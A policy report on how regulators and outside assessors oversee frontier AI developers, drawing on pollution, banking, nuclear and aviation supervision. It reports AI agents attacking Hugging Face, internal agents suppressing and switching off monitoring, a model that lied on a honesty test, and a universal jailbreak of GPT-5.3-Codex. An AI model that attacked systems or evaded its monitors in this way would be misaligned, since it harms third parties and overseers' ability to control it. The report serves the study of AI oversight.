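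When an AI model gives a customer dangerous help, the person harmed is usually someone else. That person would be glad to complain, but must first notice the harm, trace it to an AI developer, and find out where to report it. Suppose companies notice half of the break-ins by AI agents, trace one in five of those to a developer, and report half of the ones they trace. The regulator would then hear of one break-in in twenty. These shares are invented, but any chain of this kind loses most cases. The process can still work. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, a point California's attorney general has stressed, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

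If a danger has not yet hurt anyone, the only outsiders likely to report it are watchdogs and researchers.

### What inspectors find when they follow complaints

The best evidence on whether complaints are worth following up comes from pollution regulation. In *Citizen complaints can be a useful early warning system for governments*, Colmer, Evans and Shimshack (2023) matched complaints made to the Texas environmental regulator from 2003 to 2019 with its investigations of more than 23,000 facilities. The underlying paper, *Environmental citizen complaints* (2023), draws on over 130,000 complaints.

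The regulator took complaints seriously. In an ordinary month, it investigated fewer than 3 percent of facilities. In the two months after a complaint, a facility's chance of an investigation was nearly 75 percentage points higher than in the month before. These investigations were two to four times more likely to uncover a violation than investigations that began in other ways, and the violations were more severe on average. If other investigations uncovered a violation 5 percent of the time, for example, those prompted by complaints would do so roughly 10 to 20 percent of the time. Most would still uncover no violation, but inspectors with spare time should probably start with complaints.

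The Texas study measures how often complaints are right, but not how many violations they miss. *Citizen Complaints, Regulator Behavior, and Air Pollution Emissions* (Shimshack and Evans, 2017) reports that environmental complaints often concern odors, dust, visible emissions, badly maintained equipment or strange-looking wastewater. Research on oil and gas wells similarly found that the public is better at identifying noise and smells than technical violations. For example, people living beside a refinery cannot smell benzene at the level that requires the refinery to look for a leak. Most failures inside an AI developer are also technical and hard for the public to detect.

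In Texas, complaints brought the regulator information. A Chinese experiment tested whether they work even when the regulator already has the information. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, used the hourly readings that 24,620 large polluters must send to the government, which also publishes them. The researchers randomly divided the firms into three groups and waited eight months for violations:

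- For one-seventh of the firms, they did nothing.
- For five-sevenths, volunteers complained privately, by direct message, website or hotline to the local regulator, or by telephone to the firm.
- For the last seventh, volunteers posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and tagged the local regulator.

The volunteers used nearly identical wording in public and private complaints. Across nearly 3,000 violations, public complaints cut firms' later violations by more than 60 percent compared with firms that drew no complaint. The average sulfur dioxide concentration in the firms' emissions fell by 12.2 percent. Private complaints brought only modest improvements.

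To find out why, the researchers paid a social media company to promote half of the public posts. The promoted posts averaged about eleven likes and shares, and the others fewer than one. Promotion made the regulator 40 percent more likely to reply and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the site. Local officials in China can lose their jobs over unrest about pollution, so they watch social media for early signs. An American agency might respond less to such a small increase in attention.

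Regulators did not seem to neglect other firms because of the complaints. Buntaine and colleagues had arranged for complaints to cover 95 percent of firms in some cities and 70 percent in others. Firms that received no complaints did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints, as would be expected if complaints merely diverted inspectors. Sulfur dioxide in the outdoor air was 3.5 percent lower in those cities, although the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers also found no sign that firms had responded by tampering with their monitors.

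These results support publishing complaints, up to a point. But the experiment also shows that buying likes is a cheap way to influence a regulator that responds to popularity, and a competitor could do this as easily as a researcher.

### Who complains and who does not

A few organized complainants can account for a large share of complaints. Buntaine and colleagues counted 5,336 Weibo posts about violations by the monitored firms from 2014 to 2016, and advocacy groups wrote 1,563 of them. In 2018, a single group in Jiangsu province posted 1,579 complaints. These came from official readings, so they may well have been accurate, but their geographic distribution would have partly depended on where the group chose to look.

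Residents also differ in how readily they complain. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, examines reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York City and Chicago. It uses duplicate reports to distinguish places with few problems from places where people rarely report them. If a fallen tree gets five reports in one district and one in another, residents of the second district probably report less readily, however many trees fall there. The paper finds substantial differences in reporting speed between neighborhoods, some of which are linked to income and other social conditions.

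Colmer and colleagues found no evidence that the Texas regulator responded differently to complaints depending on race or income. But a regulator that treats every complaint equally can still neglect places where people file few complaints.

AI users are spread across the world, and a person harmed by a chatbot may be a child or someone in a mental health crisis. Complaints will represent these people much less well than programmers who pay for a coding model and often discuss it online. An AI regulator could also use the duplicate method, by counting how many people separately report a failure that it knows affected many users. If a widespread failure drew only two reports, that would be a sign that the regulator is missing other failures.

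### Complaints and death rates at Stafford Hospital

Even good complaints fail if nobody compares them with other evidence. Between 2005 and early 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands went without food, water or help to reach the toilet, and relatives found them lying in soiled sheets. Receptionists with no medical training judged how urgently emergency patients needed care. Robert Francis, a lawyer who led a public inquiry into the hospital, reported in 2013 that many organizations had received warnings and that each had tended to assume somebody else would act.

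The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, received the complaints. Its board saw complaint figures but little of what patients had described. Some patients and relatives never complained because they feared that staff would treat them worse.

The death rates reached different people. In April 2007 Dr Foster, a health data company, published figures in which the trust's patients had died 27 percent more often than expected for their ages and illnesses. Managers blamed errors in how the hospital recorded diagnoses. The regional health authority commissioned academics, who questioned the statistical method. It was reasonable to check the records and the method, but doing so did not show whether patients on the wards were getting enough to drink.

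Monitor, a national regulator that looked mainly at finances and management, granted the trust more independence in February 2008. The Healthcare Commission, the national regulator for quality of care, had been receiving alerts about the trust's death rates and began an investigation the following month. The two regulators had not combined their information before Monitor made its decision.

Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital in late 2007, did part of that work. She founded a campaign group called Cure the NHS, which collected families' accounts and took them to officials and the press. Dozens of families described the same neglect on the same wards, which made it much harder to dismiss their accounts as isolated bad nights or the death rate as a recording error.

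Newspapers later reported 400 to 1,200 unnecessary deaths, but Francis cautioned that death rates cannot show how many deaths the hospital could have avoided. A regulator could still have used the rates to decide where to look and the complaints to decide what to look for. Francis recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which had replaced the Healthcare Commission, get access to complaints about hospitals and read them as well as count them.

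### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, so watchdogs that have suffered no harm can still check a developer by comparing its framework with what it publishes about each model.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, says that OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to receive that label. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required at that level, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's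 claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The disagreement is over one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, the column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in "large-scale internal deployment," and sets no further condition. The next column describes the risks, including that a model could escape OpenAI's controls if it combined cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

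OpenAI replied that it had meant to require the safeguard only for models with both abilities. It called its wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. It also told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests or in the judgment of its internal experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

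Based on the text alone, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument, because the condition appears in the description of the risk and not in the requirement. OpenAI's explanation of the purpose is plausible, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape. But OpenAI gave that explanation in the same document that announced the model, and a framework does little to constrain a company that can reinterpret it on the day of a release.

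OpenAI's position would also be stronger if it could measure long-range autonomy well. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. Because it could not rule out dangerous cybersecurity skills, it assumed the model had them, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that such risks call for. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether OpenAI needed the safeguard, and much less about whether the safeguard was in place.

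California does not appear to have announced any finding. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 doesn't let private parties sue over a breach (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so outsiders such as the Midas Project can complain but depend on the attorney general to act.

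California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Press accounts of the suit do not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state is suing under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and that the company says California has singled it out over a problem every major developer has found.

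### What published documents can and cannot reveal

These checks work best when a framework sets a numerical limit. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account from the Midas Project itself, gives an example from xAI. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score exceeded it.

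Google's case required more inference. In February 2026, Google released an improved reasoning mode called Deep Think and told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, a model it had already evaluated. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the release, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that newer model. The suspicion may be right, but only Google's records could prove it.

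A vague framework gives watchdogs little to check. Gallagher reports that the separate document Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53 defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. If this description is fair, Anthropic could do little that would violate the document.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI denied breaking the law and said that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework (Capital, *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*). The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate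 assessment for loss of control.

Outside observers cannot tell whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them and kept them private. The regulator could find out by asking for the assessments and their dates.

Internal use is even harder for outsiders to check. The safeguard in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned what the model did inside OpenAI, and outsiders knew about the company's monitoring only because OpenAI described it in the system card. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, but not when they keep a model inside the company. They send the state quarterly summaries of internal risks, but the public does not see them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which readers could not have discovered from its earlier documents.

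A watchdog's allegation is therefore most useful to a regulator as a source of questions for the developer. In the February dispute, the attorney general could have asked how widely OpenAI employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, which safeguards were running, and what the autonomy tests showed. The Midas Project had already identified the clause that made these questions relevant.

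### Where an outsider should report

An outsider who wants to report an AI developer in California has to choose between offices. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel where the public can report critical safety incidents, but that category usually excludes a break-in with no injuries. After the Hugging Face attack, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) asked anyone who knew of similar incidents to use the department's general reporting page. In Europe, companies that build on a general-purpose model can file a formal complaint against its developer. A company that the model attacks does not have that right, though anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act.

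Each jurisdiction should have one address where anyone can report any suspected safety failure. The office that receives the reports can pass each one to the right agency. The person reporting should not have to know whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident, since even the developer's lawyers may disagree about that.

Every complainant should receive an acknowledgement with a case number and, eventually, an answer. The attorney general may have good reasons to keep an investigation secret, but can still confirm that a complaint arrived and later say that the office has closed it. The regulator should also publish how many complaints it receives about each developer and how long it takes to respond. This would add some public pressure to respond to private complaints, which regulators in the Chinese experiment found easy to neglect, without giving an advantage to complainants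 who buy likes on social media.

Security researchers need a separate reporting route because the reports themselves can be dangerous. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards on many different requests. The institute had OpenAI's permission to test the model. An independent researcher who did the same might break the terms of service and lose access, or fear a lawsuit. The regulator should accept such findings in encrypted form, let few people read them, and give the developer a deadline for repairs. Lawmakers would have to protect researchers who test in good faith. OpenAI also pays outsiders who report certain flaws to it, so the regulator could ask developers for copies of the most serious reports they receive this way.

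Companies that AI agents attack need a way to report the attack at any hour without having to name the attacker. The reporting form should have fields for the time of the attack, the network addresses involved and the method, along with instructions to preserve logs. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator can then send these details to all of them and ask each to search its records by a fixed date. In the earlier example, this would remove the step at which four out of five cases were lost, and the regulator would hear of one break-in in four instead of one in twenty. Some of the reported attacks would turn out to be the work of ordinary criminals, but those reports would still be useful to the police.

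Finally, the office needs to link complaints about the same developer. Regulators do not do this automatically. When people complained about an oil or gas well, inspectors visited that well but did not step up inspections of the owner's other wells. An AI regulator should file every complaint by developer, model and date, alongside incident reports, employees' tips and quarterly figures. It should share the file with other authorities that oversee the same company. If a hosting company in Germany reports strange traffic involving a model in the same week that a researcher in Ohio reports that the model has ignored its limits, one official should see both reports together.

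## Supervisors and assessors inside the firm

Officials who have collected tips, complaints and quarterly figures about a developer still have to find out what happened inside the company. Supervision is a kind of regulation that gives them standing power to do this. Supervisors can demand almost any information from a firm without first suspecting an offense, and they can choose what to examine and how to respond. American bank and nuclear regulators both work this way and permanently assign staff to particular firms or plants.

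### Weekly work in banks and nuclear plants

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the largest American banking groups. In 2014 it had a separate team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest. These teams spend most of their time reading the bank's internal reports on each business line, its risks and its controls, which arrive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly.

Supervisors also meet regularly with people at the bank, from board members to specialists. If a weekly report shows that a trading desk exceeded its loss limit and that a manager approved an exception, the supervisors can ask why the manager agreed, who objected, and how often this has happened before.

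Several times a year the team examines one subject in depth, for example by reading a sample of loan files or checking the bank's calculations. Supervisors mainly assess how well the bank manages its own risks, but they check the raw data themselves when a question is especially important or the bank's reports look misleading. They also conduct horizontal examinations, which study the same subject at several banks at once. If they find a weakness, they can set a deadline for fixing it and follow up with formal orders and fines.

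More supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that are not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got extra attention had more stable results and their loans were less risky, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study measured supervisors' hours, so it cannot show which of their activities made the difference.

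The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and gives its inspectors offices at each of the country's 54 nuclear power plants. These resident inspectors read control room logs, attend plant meetings, watch tests and repairs, and review problems that workers have reported internally. Specialists from regional offices visit for deeper examinations. A plant must give inspectors the same immediate access that its employees have, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. That rule removes the advance notice that let polluters adjust to the EPA's six-day schedule, but resident inspectors still missed the hole at Davis-Besse.

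Supervisors have less need to live near the site, as nuclear inspectors do, when the evidence is on a computer. British bank regulators generally don't station staff at banks, though one American regulator does. AI supervisors could probably also work mostly remotely and visit when they need to examine a model's weights.

### The case for supervising AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes a law that would prohibit companies from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, interview employees and observe internal meetings. At first they might mostly spread good practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require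 changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

Wills favors supervision mainly because of uncertainty. A detailed rule written today may soon be irrelevant, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so a strict rule might block useful work without preventing any harm. Supervisors can watch for the risks and build expertise before deciding how firmly to act. They can also see what a company does with models it has not released.

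Under the test in his underlying paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, officials should have this much discretion only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The state AI laws offer some support for the first point. Their narrow definition of a reportable incident usually excludes an agent's break-in at another company, which a supervisor could still ask about. But lawmakers could widen the definition, and nobody has yet tried a broad reporting duty with real penalties, so it is too early to say that no other approach would work.

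The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. Bank and nuclear supervisors have agreed-upon measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core, while researchers do not agree on how to measure the safety of an AI model. Without an agreed measure, fixed rules are difficult to write, which favors giving supervisors discretion. A supervisor will also find it harder to justify delaying a release when the company's own scientists disagree.

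Advocates of supervision have also argued that it should be continuous, with information arriving all year, and dedicated, with a team assigned to each company. They give several reasons:

- Companies learn to satisfy a predictable reporting form without becoming safer, but cannot prepare as easily for questions they do not expect.
- The companies and their models are complicated enough that an official who visits once a year would spend much of the visit catching up.
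- A model can become dangerous during training or internal use, between the releases around which developers schedule most of their tests.
- An accident could cost far more than a supervisory team does.
- Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator can afford a team for each.

Governments may supervise banks and nuclear plants closely because of past scandals and public fear, whether or not it is worth the money, which weakens the comparison with AI. For AI, the cost at least looks manageable. Twenty supervisors at each of five developers, at $500,000 a person including overheads, would cost $50 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC (2026). Bank and nuclear regulators usually recover such costs through fees on the firms.

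Security is a more serious concern. Each supervisor who can open a developer's files is another person spies and thieves could target, and model weights would be worth a great deal to them. Supervisors can reduce the risk by examining weights only on the developer's premises and equipment, but they would still know the company's methods when they left.

Even a team of twenty cannot read everything produced by a company with thousands of employees and many more AI agents, so the team has to rely on summaries that the company prepares, which can leave things out. Banks must keep their employees' work messages so that supervisors can read them later, but traders can still talk in person without leaving a record.

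A team with continuing access has more chances to notice what is missing. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A one-off audit might have ended before those transcripts arrived.

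### Capture, and what the remedies achieve

A captured regulator serves the interests of the firm it oversees, or comes to share its outlook. Supervisors are more at risk of capture than occasional inspectors, because they see the same people every week and may hope to work for them later. They can also be lenient without breaking any rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Staff told him about a habit of deferring to the banks, and one said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

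Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, partly to encourage banks to speak openly, so outsiders cannot tell a lenient decision from a sensible one. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She later alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's handling of conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. The public could judge the dispute only because she had secretly recorded meetings.

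Bank supervision is secret partly by choice. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, apart from those on security, and its inspectors still have access to nuclear plants. An AI supervisor could also publish its reports after removing trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

The usual remedies for capture are to rotate supervisors between firms, make them wait before taking a job with a firm they supervised, and examine several firms together. Each has some evidence behind it, but also drawbacks.

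State and federal examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, which provides a natural test of rotation. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and banks in states with more lenient examiners failed more often. The study found no sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Their leniency seemed to have more to do with concern for the local economy and a lack of resources. A second agency can therefore correct errors that are not caused by corruption. Rotating examiners within one lenient agency would probably achieve less.

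Rotating supervisors also loses knowledge. If a new supervisor needs a year to understand a company, a five-year limit means spending a fifth of every posting learning. New York Fed staff had identified risks in a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase and planned to examine it, but never did. The New York Fed then reorganized its supervision in 2011, and the Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that it had lost much of its knowledge of the unit as a result. In 2012 the unit lost more than $6 billion. The NRC lets resident inspectors stay for up to seven years, which seems a reasonable compromise for reactors, because they change slowly. Shorter postings would lose less useful knowledge in AI, where much of what a supervisor knows is out of date within two years.

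Cooling-off periods are meant to keep officials from favoring future employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the agency issued lower-quality patents as a result. But a waiting period makes the job less attractive. Law and Long (2011) compared state utility commissioners and found that those subject to such restrictions had less expertise and served shorter terms. Senior federal bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. An AI regulator that wants a longer ban may have to pay former staff while it lasts, because few engineers can afford to spend years away from their field.

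The evidence for cross-firm reviews is less direct. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest US banking groups against the same hypothetical recession and found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. This doesn't show whether the common test reduced capture, but it did make the banks comparable, which makes it harder for a supervisor to accept one bank's explanations out of habit. An AI supervisor could plant the same simulated misconduct in each developer's systems and compare how much of it the monitors detect.

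### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

A regulator that lacks staff or expertise may delegate part of its work to the firm's own employees. The FAA has long done this with aircraft makers. Boeing appoints and pays engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this program, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

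The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed it for rare, fast maneuvers. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could set off this version, and faulty sensors did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

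The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change. But the FAA engineers who certified the aircraft and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about it.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the FAA had known about this, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 percent of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

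These employees had almost unlimited access and deep expertise, which outside supervisors usually lack. But Boeing decided their pay and promotions and was racing to compete with Airbus. The regulator learned little from them because speaking up was risky and nobody outside was asking the right questions.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each representative, assign its own advisers to them, and penalize managers who interfere, but the FAA continued to delegate. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and the head of the FAA later told senators that the agency had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA put more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factories.

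AI developers also employ knowledgeable safety teams, and a regulator short of engineers will be tempted to rely on them. This is safer if the teams can speak to the regulator without a manager's permission and if the regulator's own staff repeat a sample of their work.

### What the European AI Office can demand

The European AI Office is the closest to a statutory supervisor that frontier AI developers have. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the Office. The Office can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions. If this information is not enough, or if the Office suspects a large-scale risk to the public, it can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to help, and demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk,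 or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, the same maximum as for other breaches, for refusing a request or giving incomplete or misleading answers. This is a much stronger incentive to answer honestly than California's $1 million cap. The Office can also ask questions before it has proof of a breach, so it could follow up a researcher's warning about a lawful but dangerous decision.

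These powers resemble a bank supervisor's, but the AI Act does not require the Office to use them continuously. Its rules for general-purpose models don't provide for weekly reports, regular meetings or officials based at a developer. An official who sends a written question has to know roughly what to ask. It is also uncertain whether the Office's powers or the incident-reporting rules cover unreleased models, and the companies with the most capable unreleased models are mostly in California.

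### Assessors whom the companies invited in

In the United States, AI companies themselves have begun to offer outsiders access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise of "employee-like access." Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluation but does not explain how the evaluation should work.

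Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An outsider with only the finished model also cannot check whether the company's monitors cover all internal uses.

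Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded assessor. Anthropic is paying for the work, and it already had a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators arguing that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says it funded the work directly because it was urgent and no settled system existed, and that in the long run the money should come from a shared pool or governments. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

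An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this could matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. Still, Anthropic chooses and pays Faculty, much as the factories ordinarily chose and paid their auditors.

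OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The program covers four organizations, each with a different task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
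| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer study intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the material on offer includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. Outsiders have rarely seen any of this. But the access is narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower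 than METR had proposed.

The assessors also have limited contact with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

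The list of approved employees is probably the most damaging restriction. An engineer will not report that a manager switched off a monitor if the assessor has to tell the company first. The nuclear inspectors have no such rule, so a plant worker can approach an inspector in a corridor.

The program's four studies also don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as the blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That question matters most for enforcing the state laws. The assessors may learn a great deal about OpenAI's models without learning whether the company has followed the framework that California requires it to follow.

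### Who decides what assessors may publish

Amodei had promised that assessors could publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over publication in their negotiations. Its sources said the companies feared that assessors would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. The companies had discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two developers at once.

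Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that assessors could disclose any major redactions.

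Both concerns are legitimate, and they conflict because the same facts can be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. The ban on working at two developers would prevent leaks, but it would also rule out comparisons across firms, which bank supervisors rely on.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November give assessors more freedom than a company's contractors usually have, with several exceptions. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The public will therefore learn least about internal models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to check.

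Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work as an essential part of the agreement. This right has some force, since readers will notice if Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm an important claim, although they will not learn what the claim was.

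Assessors may also hold back even when nothing is redacted. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A supervisor with a legal right to enter would not have this concern, because it would not need an invitation.

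### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company told CNBC they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

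Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and an employee may break a reasonable rule in the belief that the disclosure serves safety. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with assessors, because an engineer may not know exactly what they are allowed to share.

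California law probably does little to reassure them. SB 53 lists the people to whom safety staff can safely report a danger, but outside assessors are not on the list, so an employee who warns one may have no protection under that law. Legislators could add assessors. Until then, a developer could at least use its agreement with an assessor to state which information employees may share and promise not to punish them for sharing it.

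### Invited assessors and statutory supervisors

| | US bank supervisors | NRC inspectors | European AI Office | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly all records, and staff at every level | The whole plant, at any time | Documents and models, on demand | Agreed models, records and employees, for weeks or months |
| Pay | Largely from bank fees or the central bank's own income | Mostly from fees that plants must pay | EU budget | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing and office space |
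| Publication | Mostly secret | Most inspection reports are public | Must protect trade secrets | Public reports, after redaction |
| Power to compel | Orders, fines and limits on business | Orders, fines and shutdown | Fines, restrictions and recall | None |

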